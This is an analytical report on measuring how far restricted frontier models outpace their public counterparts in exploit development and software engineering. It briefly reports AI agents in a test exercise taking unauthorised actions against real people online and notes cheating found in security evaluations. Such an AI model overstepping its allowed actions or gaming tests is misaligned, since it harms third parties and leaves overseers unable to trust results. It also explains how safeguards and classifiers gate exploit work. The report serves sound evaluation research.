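# Measuring the capability gap between restricted and public frontier AI models in security research and software engineering

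## How AI developers came to offer restricted and public versions of their strongest models

Since April 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI models have limited access to some of them. Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google (maker of Gemini) each have a restricted tier, which is a model or a configuration of one that only people vetted by the developer or a government may use. Each company also has a public tier, which consists of the models that any paying customer can use with their standard safeguards on. The capability gap is the difference between what users of the two tiers can get done.

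Security research and software engineering matter most here. Security research is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use, and developers give it as their main reason for restricting access. Software engineering is the ordinary writing and repair of programs. Far more customers do this work, and they would also lose something if the stronger model stayed restricted.

### A flaw, an exploit and a CVE

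The Chrome web browser uses a component called V8 to run the programs inside web pages. These programs keep data in lists, and each list sits in memory next to other data. If a program tries to read item 5,000 of a ten-item list, V8 has to catch the mistake with a test called a bounds check.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a case in which V8 left out a bounds check that was needed. V8 translates a page's program into faster code and leaves out checks that appear unnecessary. An error in the translation let an undefined value turn into a very large number. V8 could then treat that number as a valid position in a list and skip the bounds check, so the page could read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else.

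A flaw that an attacker could use in this way is a vulnerability. An exploit is a program that uses the vulnerability to gain unauthorised control, in this case by making Chrome run the attacker's instructions. Writing an exploit can be much harder than finding the vulnerability. V8 keeps web page data in a sandbox, a walled-off region of memory, and an attacker would generally need another vulnerability to get out of it. OpenAI's researchers found both vulnerabilities using one of the company's restricted models. Google fixed the translation error, which is now listed as CVE-2026-15903 in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, but anyone who has not installed the fix still has the flaw.

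Defenders also write exploits, both to prove that a flaw is serious and to rerun after a repair to check that it worked. The wording of a request therefore often doesn't show whether it came from an attacker or a defender. One way to address this is to vet the person asking, which is the idea behind the restricted tier.

### Weights, safeguards and harnesses

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers, and they hold what it has learned. Two products with the same weights have the same underlying ability, even if their names and prices differ. Further training changes the weights and produces a related but different model.

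Safeguards stop a model from doing some of the things it is able to do. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks GPT-5.5, the company's public model at the time, for a demonstration exploit of a published CVE. A classifier, a separate model or internal probe that screens requests and answers and can trigger a block, may flag the chat, and the user then gets a notice. Or the request may reach GPT-5.5, whose refusal training leads it to decline and offer something harmless, such as a tool that checks whether a machine runs the vulnerable version.

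A developer can switch off a classifier for one customer without changing the model's weights, but trained refusals are part of the weights, and removing them generally takes more training. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, its public model that summer. In an internal test of advanced security requests, Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and only 2.0% with the access level that removes the outer screening. OpenAI trained a separate model to complete more of these requests.

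When the classifiers on Anthropic's public Fable models block a request, an older and weaker model, called the fallback, answers it. In the November version, Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked security requests and Claude Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

The harness can also change the outcome of a comparison. A model alone only produces text, so to search a large program for flaws it needs software that opens files, runs commands and feeds back the results. The harness is this software together with the instructions, the time limit and the allowance of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On ExploitBench, a test of turning V8 flaws into exploits, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of the company's security-trained model when each had 300 turns, but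 the difference shrank at 600 turns. Both results are correct, but either one alone would give a poor idea of how far apart the two models are.

### The releases from April to November 2026

OpenAI set a precedent in 2019 when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. The company released smaller versions first and the full model in November.

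On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. It restricted access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives the organisations behind widely used software early access so that they can find and fix flaws in that software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

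Everyone else had Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its skill at finding flaws to its general skill at understanding and changing complex software. Restricting it for security reasons therefore also kept the company's best programming model from the public.

Most of the evidence for that decision came from Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, and then checked one of Anthropic's claims. An Anthropic researcher had described a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an outsider crash a server with a couple of pieces of data. Willison found a matching fix, dated 25 March, and traced the surrounding code back about 27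 years. The flaw therefore seems to have been real and old, but this doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 would have missed it.

Willison also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel, as saying that security reports written with AI had gone from obviously wrong to real about a month before, across open-source projects. This was before Glasswing began, which suggests that models already on sale were getting better at the same work. The public models in April were weaker than the restricted ones, but they were probably still capable of finding real security flaws.

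OpenAI took a different approach on 7 May with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI said that it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. A middle level of access gave verified defenders GPT-5.5 itself with looser screening. At that level, GPT-5.5 would write a demonstration exploit for use in a test environment but would not run it against a live outside target, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber would do both.

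Anthropic changed its own arrangement on 9 June. It launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners, and Anthropic described the two as "the same underlying model". Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a third configuration for biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. Two months after it had held back Mythos Preview, the company was selling the public a model that it considered roughly as able or somewhat better, with part of that ability blocked. (Washington briefly forced Anthropic to suspend both models that same month.)

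Anthropic reported from early data that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. That figure covers all customers, most of whom presumably never ask a security question. A security researcher would encounter the blocks far more often.

GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on 10 August. OpenAI built it on GPT-5.6 Sol and this time trained it for ability as well as permissiveness. In the company's own tests, it did better than Sol on some security tasks and worse on others. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a further-trained version of the public GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI first offered to selected customers it had already approved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat Astra on most security tasks, including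 tasks that Astra attempted without refusing. If that is right, OpenAI's restricted model is now not only less likely to refuse than its public one but also more capable, which was hardly the case in May.

Anthropic continued to release its models in pairs. On 1 September, it made Fable 5.1 generally available and restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. The 5.2 pair followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as the same underlying model, and Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) notes that this had also been true before.

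Google adopted this practice later, and its restrictions have been short. In July it introduced a security model for defenders, which *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented as a quick and efficient way to find and patch vulnerabilities. In September it introduced the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) described as limited access to Google's cyber defence tools for governments and trusted partners.

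On 30 September Google applied the same approach to its strongest general model, Gemini 4 Argon. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to vetted security experts, Arab News reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The experts got it through Fairwind, without guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Paying users got access about two weeks later.

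Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to a small group of defenders on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its wider release thirteen days later, on 10 November. Businesses, paying developers and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month in the United States then got access, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google ran its published security tests of Carbon without guardrails, so the scores may overstate what a public user gets on security work.

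The table covers the period up to mid-November 2026 and pairs each restricted model with its natural public counterpart. The models' weights are not public, so the last column relies on the companies' statements about their own products.

| Restricted from | Restricted model | Public counterpart | Same weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.6 | No |
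| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 | No: further training, mainly to refuse less |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5 | Yes |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | No: Sol with further security training |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Earlier Gemini models; Argon itself from mid-October | No at first, then apparently yes |
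| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Gemini 4 Argon; Carbon itself from 10 November | No at first, then apparently yes |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | No: Astra with further security training |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes |

A restricted model's public counterpart does not always remain the developer's best public model for long. By late October Anthropic was also selling Claude Opus 5.5, which did better than Fable 5.1 on nearly every test in the comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 also did better than the restricted Mythos 5.1 on both of the security tests shown. Vetted security teams could apply to use Opus 5.5 with fewer blocks. Mythos 5.1 was therefore probably not the strongest security model Anthropic offered for a few weeks, until Mythos 5.2 put the restricted line ahead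 again.

OpenAI's pairs differ in both training and safeguards, so it is hard to say how much of a gap comes from each. Anthropic's pairs are easier to interpret, as long as comparisons from April are kept separate from those since June. In April the two tiers were different models, and people outside Glasswing had the weaker one for every task, including ordinary programming. Since June each Mythos model and its Fable counterpart have been the same model with different safeguards, so a Fable user should fall behind only on tasks that trigger those safeguards.

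## Deciding what to compare and in what units

The first step in measuring the gap is to name the two systems to compare, including the safeguards on each. Published tables can make it hard to tell which models are being compared. In the results Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2, the columns for two public models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, list scores of 76.3% and 61% on CyScenarioBench, a security test. Small labels in the cells show that these scores belong to two restricted models, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, the two developers' scores also come from different sets of tasks, so they aren't comparable.

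OpenAI's ExploitGym results for GPT-6 Cyber compare it with another restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. On this test of turning known flaws into working exploits, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, according to Help Net Security. The 16.4-point difference measures progress between restricted models, and the gap between GPT-6 Cyber and public models could be larger or smaller.

### Splitting the gap in two

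Let s(w, g) be the score that a model with weights w gets on some test under safeguards g. Call the restricted tier's weights and safeguards wR and gR, and the public tier's wP and gP. The scores as served are then s(wR, gR) for a restricted user and s(wP, gP) for a public one, and the gap between them has two parts:

s(wR, gR) − s(wP, gP) = [s(wR, gR) − s(wP, gR)] + [s(wP, gR) − s(wP, gP)]

The left bracket is the model difference, which compares two sets of weights under the same safeguards. The right bracket is the safeguard difference, which compares the same weights under two sets of safeguards. The score s(wP, gR) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels in the total.

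Suppose, for illustration, that the restricted model solves 80% of the tasks and the public model as served solves 20%, a gap of 60 points. If the public model would solve 70% under the restricted tier's safeguards, the model difference is 10 points and the safeguard difference is 50. The developer could then give a trusted customer most of the missing ability by changing a setting, and an attacker who got round the safeguards would also gain most of it. If the public model would solve only 25% under those safeguards, neither the customer nor the attacker would gain much. The scores of 80% and 20% are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the public model's score under the restricted tier's safeguards.

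The size of each part can depend on which safeguards are held fixed. If the public tier's classifiers block every task on a test, applying them to the restricted model too would give both models the same score, and the model difference would appear to be zero. The formula avoids this by comparing the two models under the restricted tier's looser safeguards, where a difference in ability can affect the scores.

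Trained refusals complicate the split because they are part of the weights, but it makes more sense to count them with g, since they block an ability the model has. This choice matters for OpenAI's internal test of advanced security requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer screening and 1.5% with it. Using 2.0% as the score with safeguards off would give a model difference of 93 points and a safeguard difference of half a point. However, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns, so most of the 93 points probably come from refusals rather than lower ability. Testing this would require a version of Sol trained to refuse less but not trained to be any better at security work.

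Usually only the developer can produce such a version, because outsiders don't have the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview mentions a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which the company used in some of its risk tests. But OpenAI lets people approved for Daybreak, its vetted-access programme, turn on reduced refusals for a single request in its Codex programming app. An approved security team could run the same task with normal and reduced refusals, although some trained refusals would probably remain.

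The public model's score as served can also depend on the product. In Anthropic's apps, blocked security requests went to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic blocked such requests by default when programmers connected their own software to Fable 5. A task that got a weaker answer in the apps could therefore get no answer through a programmer's own software.

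### Three pairs of models

Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 have different weights, and the gap between them comes mainly from the models rather than their safeguards. The gap also appears in ordinary programming, where security safeguards should rarely interfere. Safeguards may still explain some of it, since Anthropic ran the tests in its system card with safeguards on unless it stated otherwise.

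Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same weights, so the model difference is zero and the whole gap comes from safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. For the two security tests in the same table, where the gap is probably largest, Anthropic gives a score for Mythos but not for Fable. The table also includes Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws in Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, so the model difference between those two is about 8.3 points.

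OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber further than GPT-6 Astra and also limited what public users can do with Astra. The public version reviews code for flaws and repairs them but refuses to write demonstration exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Some of this restriction is in the model's weights, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes training the model to refuse harmful security requests more reliably.

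OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber also did better on most of the tasks that Astra did not refuse, which is reasonable evidence of a difference between the models. Testing Astra with its refusals removed would give better evidence, because the tasks it does not refuse may not be typical. They may be easier, or involve less of the exploit work that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to do.

Two models can also be close on one kind of work and far apart on another. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, a public model, had become better at identifying flaws but was still substantially behind the restricted Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

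### Points, ratios, odds, months and cost

The same result can look large or small depending on the unit. Help Net Security described Mythos 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 on CVE Rediscovery as a relative increase of 10.2%. The same lead is 8.3 points, or about 44% fewer missed flaws.

The choice matters even more when comparing gaps across tests. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs, and that Opus 4.6 solved 80.8%. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym and Opus 4.6 on 15. Including attempts that got in through a flaw other than the intended one raises these counts to 226 and 36.

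| | SWE-bench Verified | ExploitGym, intended flaw | ExploitGym, any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 17.5% | 25.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Difference in points | 13.1 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
| Mythos Preview's successes divided by Opus 4.6's | 1.2 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| Opus 4.6's failures divided by Mythos Preview's | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Odds ratio | 3.7 | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview's odds are 93.9 to 6.1, or about 15.4, and Opus 4.6's are 80.8 to 19.2, or about 4.2. Dividing 15.4 by 4.2 gives an odds ratio of about 3.7.

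The gap in programming is nearly as large as the gap in exploit development when both are measured in percentage points. The exploit gap looks much larger as an odds ratio, while the programming gap looks larger as a ratio of failure rates. Counting exploits that used any flaw increases the exploit gap in percentage points but lowers its odds ratio.

Points are the easiest unit to understand, because they give the number of extra tasks solved out of every hundred, but they can mislead near the top and bottom of the scale. On a test where Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, no model could beat it by more than 19.2 points. Easy tests may leave no room for a gap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models hacking exercises at different levels. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview scored about 85% to 95% on the beginner-level exercises, level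 with public models such as Opus 4.6.

The ratio of failures is useful when someone has to check and redo whatever the model gets wrong. When success rates are low, it can hide large gains, and on ExploitGym a tenfold rise in successes barely changes it. When success rates are high, it is sensitive to faulty tasks. If 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had errors that made them impossible to pass, removing them would lower the failure rate to about 1.2% for Mythos Preview and 14.9% for Opus 4.6. The ratio of failures would then rise from 3.1 to about 13, and the odds ratio from 3.7 to about 15.

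Odds ratios are the best of these units for comparing tests with very different average scores, because they magnify differences near 0% and 100%. But they are easy to misread, since an odds ratio of 12.5 doesn't mean 12.5 times as many successes. They also become unstable when successes are rare. Opus 4.6 had only 15 successes on ExploitGym, and if each task counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 7 to 21. The odds ratio is infinite when the weaker model never succeeds, as on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview got full control of the program for 21 of 41 flaws and Opus 4.6 for none.

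Expressing a gap in months makes it easier to picture. In July 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models did about as well on security work as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This figure depends on how fast the leading models were improving at the time, so the same score difference can equal two months in one year and eight in another. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The full length of a lead is also unknown until a public model catches up.

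Cost per success can separate models that have the same score. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so it has no cost per success.

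It is easy to leave failed runs out of the cost per success. A model that costs $100 a run and succeeds one time in five costs about $500 per success, even though its median successful run costs $100. This measure also depends on prices, which developers can change without changing the model.

No single unit works for every purpose, so a report of a gap should at least give the number of successes and attempts for both models, which lets readers calculate percentage-point differences and ratios. Percentage points are probably best for measuring what a customer loses on one kind of work, and odds ratios are probably best for judging whether the gap is larger in security than in programming.

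### Who can run the comparison

Anyone can buy access to a public model, but an outside tester needs the developer's permission to use a restricted one. AISI has had this kind of access several times. It tested Mythos Preview before release and, according to AISI, later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the weights saved during training. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer checkpoint completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

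AISI also compared Mythos Preview with the public Opus 4.6. It ran each model ten times on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the results. This is better evidence of a gap than two scores from separate announcements, because the same tester gave both models the same task and token budget.

Developers sometimes let AISI test public models with their safeguards off. The OpenAI models in the Zero Energy test lacked the guardrails of the public versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI described the results as a minimum for what the models can do. It also disclosed that a configuration error had given the models more initial access to the network than intended, although they had no login details. The result is therefore weaker evidence that they could break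 into such a network from outside.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the American government. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before their releases in late 2024. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading American closed models on security work. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so testing it required no special access. The assessment helps show how far freely available models trail the leading closed ones, but it doesn't compare an American developer's restricted and public tiers.

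Private organisations have received access as well. Help Net Security reports that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did AISI and another outside tester, Frontier Design. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 tasks involving real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These are successive general models, so this again compares generations.

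Testing a model with fewer safeguards can be dangerous. AISI ran a security exercise 122 times in July, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some, and neither was in a configuration that customers could buy, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Developers therefore have a reason to limit access to such models to testers who can isolate them properly, even though this leaves fewer people to check the developers' claims.

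As a compromise, the developer can run its own model and the benchmark's creators can check the results. Anthropic did this with ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built. Cheng and colleagues describe how Anthropic ran the Claude models and gave all the results and transcripts to the researchers, who verified them. A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a test, so reviewers can read it to check whether the model built an exploit or cheated. This check matters because AISI found cheating in all of its own security evaluations.

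Transcripts can't prove which weights produced them or show whether the developer left out any runs. Checking transcripts is therefore better than relying on the developer alone, but worse than letting an outsider run the model.

### What a claim about the gap should state

A claim that a restricted model is ahead of a public one should include the following information about both models:

- The checkpoint. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview under the same name within about a month.
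- The safeguards, including any trained refusals. Without this, readers can't separate the model difference from the safeguard difference.
- The harness. ExploitBench used an identical one for every model, while ExploitGym used the one that each developer recommended, so gaps between developers on ExploitGym partly reflect their tools. OpenAI ran both tests on its own internal versions, which makes its scores harder to compare with Anthropic's.
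- The budget of time, turns or tokens, and the effort setting. AISI found that raising the budget changes both the measured ability of models and how fast they appear to improve.
- The number of runs. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.
- Who ran the test, and who checked the results.

The ExploitGym comparison meets part of this standard. Cheng and colleagues state that Anthropic ran both models with its Claude Code harness, allowed two hours per attempt and switched off some of the target software's defences. They don't state the checkpoint, the models' safeguards or the number of attempts at each task. These unreported details could easily account for a gap of a few points, but probably not for the gap of 157 successes to 15.

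## Measuring the difference in turning known flaws into working exploits

Tests of exploit development usually start from a flaw that someone has already found and fixed. The tester installs the old version of the software on an isolated machine, tells the model about the flaw and checks whether the model can use it to take control. The tester gives every model the same flaws to exploit, so the results are easy to compare. Current versions of the software include the fixes, so a leaked exploit would threaten only people who hadn't updated.

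The hard part is deciding what counts as success. *CyberGym* (2025) tests whether a model can reproduce each of 1,507 real flaws, which in practice means making the program crash. A crash shows that the flaw is real, but an attacker needs much more to take over a machine. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both published in May 2026, measure how far beyond a crash a model can get.

### How far each model gets

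*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of writing an exploit into 16 capabilities on five levels, using 41 repaired flaws in Chrome's V8 component. At the lowest level, the model's code reaches the faulty part of V8. The model then has to trigger the flaw, gain control over memory inside V8's sandbox, get beyond the sandbox, and finally run instructions of its own choosing. Security researchers call this last step arbitrary code execution. Cheng and colleagues compare it, in a browser, to taking control of an entire tab.

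Programs check each step without relying on the judgement of a person or another AI model. To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the checker puts a random number there and compares it with the number the exploit returns. The exploit has to pass this test three times, each with a different memory layout. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, which would be wrong as soon as the layout changed, and none of them earned credit.

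Each model got a description of the flaw, its fix, the same six tools and 300 turns. A turn is one round of reasoning and one action. V8's normal defences stayed on. The table shows four of the nine models and counts a flaw at a given stage if the model reached that stage in at least one of three attempts.

| Flaws out of 41 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
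| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Controlled memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Got beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own instructions | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost every model could reach the faulty code, which is unsurprising because the repair shows where it is. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 10 flaws at the triggering stage and by 22 at the next one. None of the eight public models ran its own instructions in this setup. A test that counted only crashes would have shown a moderate lead and missed most of the difference.

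Anthropic's figure of 21 out of 41 for Mythos Preview includes a second round of three attempts, in which the harness sent the model reminders, such as to submit its work before it ran out of turns. Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws without reminders, 16 with them, and 21 in at least one round. No other model exploited any in either round, but GPT-5.5 fully exploited one flaw in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. A week later, Cheng and colleagues reported that the only other successful model on the project's leaderboard had exploited two, also in its developer's harness.

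A limit on turns doesn't account for differences in price between models. An attempt cost $204 on average with Mythos Preview, $51 with GPT-5.5 and $30 with Opus 4.7, so the same budget would have bought four attempts with GPT-5.5 for every one with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's three attempts at each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited.

Lee and Brumley argue that the public models didn't fail simply because they ran out of turns, since their failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left instead of clustering at the limit. This is reasonable evidence that longer runs wouldn't have helped, but more attempts might have, since even Mythos Preview typically succeeded in only two of its three attempts at the flaws it exploited.

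Safeguards may also have lowered some of the public models' scores, since Lee and Brumley used them through the ordinary paid developer interfaces. GPT-5.5 redirected V8 for one flaw, so its safeguards evidently didn't block everything. But it's hard to tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from the models themselves and how much from safeguards.

### Counting successes across 898 flaws

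*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by testing the OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' vetted-access programmes, which switched off the outer screening. The models could still refuse tasks because of their training, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 for this reason. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on this test therefore comes mostly from the models themselves.

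ExploitGym has 898 repaired flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs and code libraries, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the repair. It then attacks a separate copy of the program that has access to a random code called a flag. The model can read the flag only by breaking in, so submitting the right flag proves that an exploit worked.

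The main score counts only exploits that used the intended flaw, and an AI judge reads the transcript to check this. Each model had one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit, and several standard defences were switched off on the targets. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on.

| | Ordinary software (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Total, any flaw | Total with defences on |
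|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (17.5%), but some of the tasks are probably impossible. Many flaws that crash a program can't give an attacker control of it, and Wang and colleagues don't have a known working exploit for every task. They privately estimated that 60% to 70% of the flaws are exploitable with the defences off, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI used 65%, which gives about 584 solvable tasks (0.65 × 898).

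On that basis, Mythos Preview solved 157 of 584 tasks, or about 27%, and Opus 4.6 solved 15, or about 2.6%. The gap grows from 15.8 to 24.3 percentage points, although neither model solved any more tasks. Mythos Preview still has about ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6. If the solvable share were 60%, Mythos Preview's score would be 29%, and if it were 70%, the score would be 25%.

There are two small reasons to doubt the count of 157. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 and used only a Claude-based judge, whereas two judges scored the other models. Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 exploits. The OpenAI-based judge agreed with the experts every time, but the Claude-based judge wrongly credited two exploits that had used a different flaw. At that error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes shouldn't count. Mythos Preview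 also got an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical. The file may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

The choice of public model matters much more. Opus 4.7 was newer than Opus 4.6 but exploited only 7 flaws, often because it classified a flaw as unexploitable early and stopped. GPT-5.5 exploited 120, about three quarters as many as Mythos Preview, but did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 didn't, but missed 29 that GPT-5.5 solved.

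But an ordinary OpenAI customer couldn't have used GPT-5.5 in this way. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. Mythos Preview had 142 more successes than Opus 4.6 and 37 more than GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards. With the default filters, GPT-5.5 would probably have had no successes.

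More time would probably have widened the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's two models also had runs of up to six hours. In those runs, Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about half an hour, at roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

Mythos Preview's relative lead over GPT-5.5 grew from about 1.3 times as many successes with the defences off to 2.1 times as many with them on. Opus 4.6 succeeded only with the defences off. The scores with defences on are probably a better guide to attacks on real software, although they are based on far fewer successes.

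ExploitGym and ExploitBench give very different success rates for similar work. With V8's defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of the 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym (9%) and 18 of the 41 in ExploitBench (44%). ExploitBench uses flaws that researchers already knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable, shows the model the fix and allows three attempts. Mythos Preview did much better than Anthropic's public models on both tests, but neither percentage is a general success rate against Chrome.

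### When a few flaws decide the result

A large number of trials can make a result look more certain than it is. In April, Anthropic tested its models on flaws in the Firefox 147 browser that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had found 50 groups of crashes in that version. The models had to choose a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that could copy a secret file. Anthropic ran five trials starting from each group, 250 in all. A controlled crash earned half a point and full code execution earned one.

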